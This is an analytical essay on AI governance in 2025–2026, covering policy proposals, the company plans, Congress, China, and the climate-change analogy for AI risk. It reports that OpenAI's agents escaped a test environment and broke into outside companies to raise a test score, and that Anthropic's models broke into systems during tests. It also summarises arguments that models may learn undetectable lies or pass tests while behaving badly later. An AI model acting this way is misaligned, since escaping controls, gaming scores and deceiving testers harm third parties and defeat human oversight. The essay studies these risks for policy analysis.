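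*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several arguments for waiting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk mean little because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until somebody shows what dangers AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors say the evidence should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Their position is compatible with cheap precautions, and they favour a registry of AI systems and incident reporting.

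Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as banning an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and are more like requiring food companies to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

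They propose 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, have outsiders assess the risks, document how to shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who reveal violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

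The case for compulsory reporting is that companies may not disclose evidence of AI's dangers voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing what had caused it. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers because a worried engineer's email can lose them a lawsuit years later. A good record also doesn't prove that a system is safe, since the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

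Opponents could object that paperwork is a burden and that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, and that if the reports persuade legislators to go further, the evidence has served its purpose. A more serious difficulty is that governments can collect evidence and not act on it. British inspectors had strong evidence that asbestos was harmful in 1930, but Britain did not ban it completely until almost seventy years later.

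Their attack on the other side's motives is less convincing. They found that five of Bommasani's 17 authors had not disclosed in the article their ties to companies that AI rules might affect. They also printed a 2024 letter on AI next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invited readers to guess which was which. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The quotations sound alike because people ask for more evidence in almost every dispute of this kind, including those over dangers that never appeared.

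On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident weakened one part of the case for waiting, the claim that escape from a developer's controls is purely hypothetical. But the agents did not cause mass casualties, and the incident does not show that people would be unable to regain control of a more capable system.

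### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the White House

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. According to Willison (2026), there were 1,324 by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

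OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. It said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Altman said the break-in was the first he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training for a time.

In September Amodei went further and called for democratic governments and industry to set a slower pace together. He also wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and the United States to work with China on safety while still restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Trump dismissed calls for regulation. But on 29 September he brought the companies' leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord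 on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The employees had asked the government to help build the means of slowing down, but they got a promise from their employers to supervise themselves and a vague mention of future laws.

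### Two plans from the companies

On 30 November 2026 Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out Amodei's proposals for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
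- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Casper distinguishes between process rules and substantive rules. The assessments, tests and embedded evaluators are mostly process rules. The power to block a model and the limits on speed are substantive rules, so they need a stronger case.

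One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Suppose a company makes a much stronger model every 90 days and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which allows about 3.5 new models a year instead of four. A 90-day wait doubles the cycle and allows two. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

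In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

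Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. At 50% its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. A model trained this way can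 get much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text.

As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Until someone specifies these, OpenAI's plan does not commit any company, including OpenAI, to anything.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) likewise describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

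The charge is plausible for parts of the plan. A large company can afford evaluators and licensed tests that a new competitor may not be able to, and a general slowdown could help today's leaders stay ahead. But a waiting period would most hurt whichever company has the strongest model, and a government that can block releases could block Anthropic's. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to ask for either.

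The critics have better evidence in the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft only put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out others, such as pacing, that were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that a company that circulates a bill is asking for that bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised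 to revise it. Here the people accusing Anthropic of self-interest were safety advocates, who complained that the company had asked for too little.

### Congress and China

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

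| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

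Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI agents keep improving at the rate they have on the Remote Labor Index, the first systems the law governed could be very different from those it was written for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a more drastic bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

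The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate because they have "seen the consequences of their inaction".

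Rivalry with China is a common argument against slowing AI development. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so that China cannot use a slowdown to catch up. After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments also set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

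Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not let either country check whether the other is holding back.

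### Why companies warn about what they build

OpenAI's leaders tried to explain this in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. They expected the technology to make the world much better, and they thought that trying to stop it would be difficult and risky, because building it gets cheaper every year and more people become able to do it. Amodei's further reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that a careful company at the front of the field can set standards that rivals have to match, for instance because the best recruits prefer to work there. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

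Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but the argument is weaker because nobody can test how dangerous AI would be if Anthropic did not exist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him as saying that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

Warnings can also serve a company's interests in other ways. Saying that a product might escape human control implies that it is powerful, and mentioning a danger in a prospectus gives some protection against lawsuits from investors. Basu reports that in September, for example, Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". None of this makes the warning false. AI companies state the danger openly while they keep building, unlike oil companies, which described uncertainty in public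 while their scientists privately expected warming.

The companies have also published incidents that embarrassed them. OpenAI did so in July, and Anthropic later described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). But when disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses what to reveal. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

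Some of the industry's money goes into opposing regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political groups that campaigns against strict AI rules. Fifteen months later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's plan for capability limits. The two positions are compatible if he wants the industry to agree on limits without a patchwork of state laws, but politicians who remember the money may doubt how much regulation he would accept. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

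### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

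The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was Korbak's way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since a company needs rules about confidential information and an employee trying to report a danger can still break them. But most outside knowledge of these systems comes from people inside the companies, so even a justified dismissal may make others less willing to speak to evaluators. Evaluators with a legal right of access, as in the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan, would depend less on employees risking their jobs.

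### Who gains now, and who would pay for a slowdown

The largest immediate gains go to a few companies and their investors. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's report on its November 2026 results. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It still made an operating loss, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for these commitments, so a long slowdown would threaten it, even though its chief executive is asking for a slower pace.

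Other people benefit from AI too. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that, in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. If a slowdown delayed such advances, some patients' health would suffer. A rule limited to the most capable new models would let hospitals keep the tools they already have, but it could delay new treatments.

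The benefits of slowing down would be spread over everyone who might otherwise suffer from an accident, including people not yet born. Some workers would also gain time to adapt. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, though employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

A slowdown would cost each company less if its rivals slowed down too. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". If every company had to stop in the same circumstances, most of that competitive cost would disappear. Companies would still pay for their unused computers, and patients would still wait for any treatments the slowdown delayed.

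## Whether CO2 is a fair comparison for AI

People who fear advanced AI often cite CO2 as a danger that scientists explained long before governments acted. The example is persuasive because the scientists were right, but that is also a reason for caution, since a critic could just as easily cite swine flu as a warning that proved wrong. Writers have used the CO2 comparison to support quite different claims, some of which require the two cases to be much more alike than others do.

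### What heeding Arrhenius would have done

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether anything people did about AI then could have predictable benefits decades later. Jonah Sinick looked at earlier attempts to plan for the distant future and discussed them by email with MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser.

Sinick thought Arrhenius had modelled the climate surprisingly well with the information he had. But Arrhenius was wrong about how fast emissions would grow and whether warming would do good or harm, both of which a government would have needed to know. If people had believed him and burned coal faster to benefit humanity, the effects would probably have been bad.

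This was a quick study. Sinick's first notes on Arrhenius came from Wikipedia and were unchecked, and MIRI published the findings after studying only a few cases, without drawing confident conclusions. Fuller histories do confirm both of Arrhenius's errors. We can only guess what would have happened if people had heeded him, because they burned coal for heat and power and might not have burned more to warm the planet.

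Sinick's other main cases were also more complicated than a sound warning that people ignored. Wiener had expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Nearly fifty years after his death, this had hardly happened, and Sinick thought better reasoning would have produced a better forecast even at the time. Sinick had assumed that *The Limits to Growth* was mostly wrong, but after reading it concluded that many of its critics and defenders had misrepresented it.

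People may take a prediction about AI seriously and still respond to it badly. For example, warnings about AI helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. People still disagree about whether OpenAI has made the world safer, but it did add another developer to the race to build advanced AI.

### Warnings that people hear and do not act on

Carlsmith uses the climate record to answer people who expect that, if AI is dangerous, weak systems will misbehave first and the world will respond in time. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and doubts that they will be enough. Developers may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or may only hide it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so incidents could become rarer while the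 danger grows. Even if every careful developer understands the danger, a less careful one may go ahead and put pressure on the rest.

Carlsmith uses CO2 as an example of people failing to act on a danger they know about. Citing Wikipedia, he dates the first calculations to 1896, attention from governments to the late 1960s and the start of a scientific consensus to the 1980s, and notes that the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later. The 1896 date makes the delay look longer than it was, because Arrhenius, who made those calculations, predicted that warming would be beneficial. But even counting from 1965, when President Johnson's advisers gave the first official warning, the delay is more than half a century, so Carlsmith's argument still holds.

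The argument also doesn't require AI to resemble CO2 closely, because one example is enough to refute the claim that clear warnings always produce an adequate response. It cannot show how often warnings fail, though, and governments did restrict CFCs within a few years of the first warning.

Carlsmith's second parallel is that a company releasing a risky AI system may put most of the risk on other people, just as a company that burns coal bears only a tiny part of the damage. However, the AI company's managers could die in a catastrophe, perhaps soon, whereas the harm to someone who emits CO2 is usually small and delayed. Carlsmith replies that a single release may add very little risk even if many releases together add a lot. If fifty systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But he also points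 out that drug companies compete hard without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation and lawsuits. Whether AI companies will behave more like drug companies or coal companies depends partly on the law.

### Calling sceptics deniers

Yampolskiy likens people who dismiss AI risk to climate change deniers, whom he blames for dangerous delays by governments. He thinks AI may leave even less room for error. If gradual progress in AI is like warming of a few degrees over a century, a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like warming of 100 degrees in a week. Yampolskiy also compares AI researchers whose income depends on AI to the oil and tobacco companies that denied the harm they caused.

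This comparison assumes that the evidence has established the danger of AI, which AI sceptics dispute. If it has, "denial" is a fair word for their view. The history of CO2 cannot settle the matter, because it includes both reasonable and unreasonable doubters. Simpson doubted Callendar in 1938, before anyone had measured the absorption bands properly, but by the time Lee Raymond questioned global warming in 1997, Exxon's own scientists had been predicting it for twenty years. Whether an AI sceptic is more like Simpson or Raymond depends on the evidence about AI.

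Yampolskiy partly concedes this. The paper reserves "denial" for people who see no risk even in existing systems, and accepts "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. Yet it also calls the legitimacy of the risk "undeniable" and recommends educating the doubters. Its evidence is a collection of sceptics' published arguments with replies, which does not test whether the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy also suggests asking juries of scientists from other fields to evaluate particular claims, which is more promising because it does not assume who is right.

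### Measured physics and unbuilt machines

A more basic objection is that the two warnings rest on different kinds of evidence. Better instruments could settle the main early doubts about CO2, but the case for advanced AI risk depends on machines nobody has built and on concepts, such as intelligence, that experts define differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops this objection. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects uncertainty about how events might unfold, which more observation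 is unlikely to settle.

By this definition, CO2 warming was also a speculative risk in 1938. So the label is no reason to think a danger is unreal, though it is a good reason to fund research. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor failures. But they object to restricting AI based on estimated probabilities, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to count nor a precise model to calculate from. Climate scientists did have physical models. However, a poorly founded estimate can be too low as well as too high.

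Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations will catch dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. As evidence that safety can be good for business, they cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's driverless unit, both of which had worse safety practices. They concede that social media went differently, because harm is much harder to trace to a particular product.

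Carlsmith replies to this kind of argument that a system can pass every test and still behave badly later, especially if it knows what the testers want. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, adds that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that AI spreads quickly without formal approval, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

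The main disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years, which would make today's limits irrelevant. Surveys of doctors can't confirm that forecast.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident partly supports each side. The company paused its training afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the break-ins happened during a test, so even testing was less safe than their argument requires.

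### Earlier predictions of the end of the world

Some critics would discount AI warnings simply because they are apocalyptic, since people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. The religion scholar Robert Geraci finds themes of ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy in popular books on AI, including a sudden end to history and new, perfect bodies. Climate scientists, by contrast, extrapolate from a process they can already observe, and later measurements confirmed many of their projections. AI researchers also have a history of broken promises. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981 and ended in disappointment in 1992.

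Resemblance to prophecy is weak evidence against a warning, because a claim can sound religious and still rest on good reasons. The perfect record of failed extinction predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Survivors would find only failures even if some of the warnings had been well founded. The broken promises about AI mostly concerned how soon it would become capable, so they are no reason to expect it to be safe. They are a reason to expect capable AI later, though recent forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low.

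The specialists' view of each warning is a more useful guide. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and rejected it. AI researchers have given no such reassurance about AI, and many of them share the worry. Earlier fears about railways and electricity mostly concerned madness or electrocution, not extinction. These are a few hand-picked cases, so they can't show how much to discount a warning.

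The critics have a stronger case when a warning has no date by which it could be proved wrong. Even a forecast with a date can take decades to test. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within five to twenty years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. People who must decide sooner have to judge it by his reasons.

### Ways in which AI may be easier

A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), points out that billions of people emit CO2, whereas a handful of laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for the most advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says AI development involves more diverse actors than climate change does. Both are partly right, because few companies can build the leading models but many others can follow with their own.

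Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, and a factory that makes them costs billions of dollars. In principle, governments could track the chips as they do nuclear material. Kapoor and Narayanan are doubtful in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Nuclear controls work reasonably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its core methods are widely known and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

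They would rather strengthen the places where an attack would do damage, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. Their evidence comes mainly from computer security, where programs that find flaws automatically have long been free to everyone and became important tools for defenders. This is a good argument about criminals misusing AI, but it is less convincing about loss of control, which would most likely begin with the most capable systems, and only a few companies have those. But a limit on these companies would gain only a few months unless it also applied to the companies trailing them.

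Many AI developers also acknowledge the danger. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay from the newsletter Second Thoughts, counts this as an advantage over the climate case and expects AI safety to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. But that estimate leaves out the benefits people would lose if AI arrived more slowly, which could be the largest cost. The climate campaigner thinks these benefits make restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels, which nobody claimed would cure cancer. But fossil fuels did heat homes and power hospitals, so climate campaigners also had to argue against something useful.

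Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its cause than harm from CO2, which would make it harder to ignore. But fast progress in AI leaves less time to respond, and Second Thoughts concludes that either safety work must speed up or regulation must slow AI down.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the treaty on CFCs as a more hopeful model. The treaty's success depended on scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and money and know-how for developing countries. There is no such consensus on AI yet. Second Thoughts also doubts that safe AI will ever be more profitable than unsafe AI, so AI may never have an equivalent of cheap solar power.

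### Advice to AI risk advocates

Second Thoughts bases its advice on one writer's reading of climate history, and *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on its author's career in climate work. Neither compares campaigns that followed its advice with those that did not.

Second Thoughts recommends patience. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they did in 2023, and no government could have required people to use them. By the time the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its large climate law of 2022, some campaign groups had spent years designing policies and getting to know politicians. AI advocates should therefore build organisations now, before they know exactly which laws they want. The essay quotes Mowshowitz: "If you want coordination later, start with coordination now."

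It is unclear whether there is time for a similar process with AI. Eighteen years passed between the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and the Kyoto Protocol, and another eighteen before the Paris Agreement. AI safety leaders expect human-level AI in far less time. Success may not last either, since the United States has again withdrawn from international cooperation on climate.

Both essays favour broad coalitions. Second Thoughts wants people who worry about spam, unemployment or extinction to treat one another as allies. *Notes from the other existential risk* advises campaigners to talk about everyday concerns, citing an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about losing jobs and only 27% about AI going rogue. But these allies may want opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would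 also concentrate power, while releasing models openly would spread power but might make containment harder. Reporting rules are easier for everyone to support than either of these policies.

Second Thoughts advises campaigners to present the problem as solvable and to look for early victories, such as a rule requiring AI-generated content to carry a hidden mark. Its example of bad communication is a 2023 article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Yampolskiy cites research on teaching people about AI risk that similarly recommends mentioning credible experts and earlier technologies, and avoiding science fiction and overly vivid disasters. The experiment in 63 countries partly supports this advice, because frightening material backfired with people who doubted climate change.

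The campaigner also warns against treating a target as a sharp threshold. Many people believed that all was lost above 1.5°C of warming, so when 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that every fraction of a degree still mattered. The date when AGI arrives could mislead people in the same way. The essay instead recommends looking for precautions that make sense under several forecasts, and praises an article co-written by the two rival camps, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts agrees that most AI harms have no sharp threshold, but makes an exception for the point at which AI escapes human control, wherever that is.

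For years climate campaigners treated adaptation as surrender, and *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that AI advocates should not repeat the mistake. Societies can adapt to job losses or more frequent cyberattacks, but not to a permanent loss of control. The essay also argues that campaigners were wrong to dismiss China as an obstacle, since it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China earns money by selling solar panels, and holding back on AI would bring it no comparable income.

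Finally, the essay advises against relying on a crisis to prompt action. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action on the scale of the problem. The essay follows the writer Roman Krznaric in arguing that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use, and it argues that AI safety lacks the movement. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the campaigner saw people react with shock, then dismiss it as only a test with the safeguards off. That was in the summer, before the White House accord and the latest bills in Congress, so the incident may have had more effect than the essay suggests. The ozone hole had a large effect partly because governments had already signed a framework treaty when Farman's team reported it.
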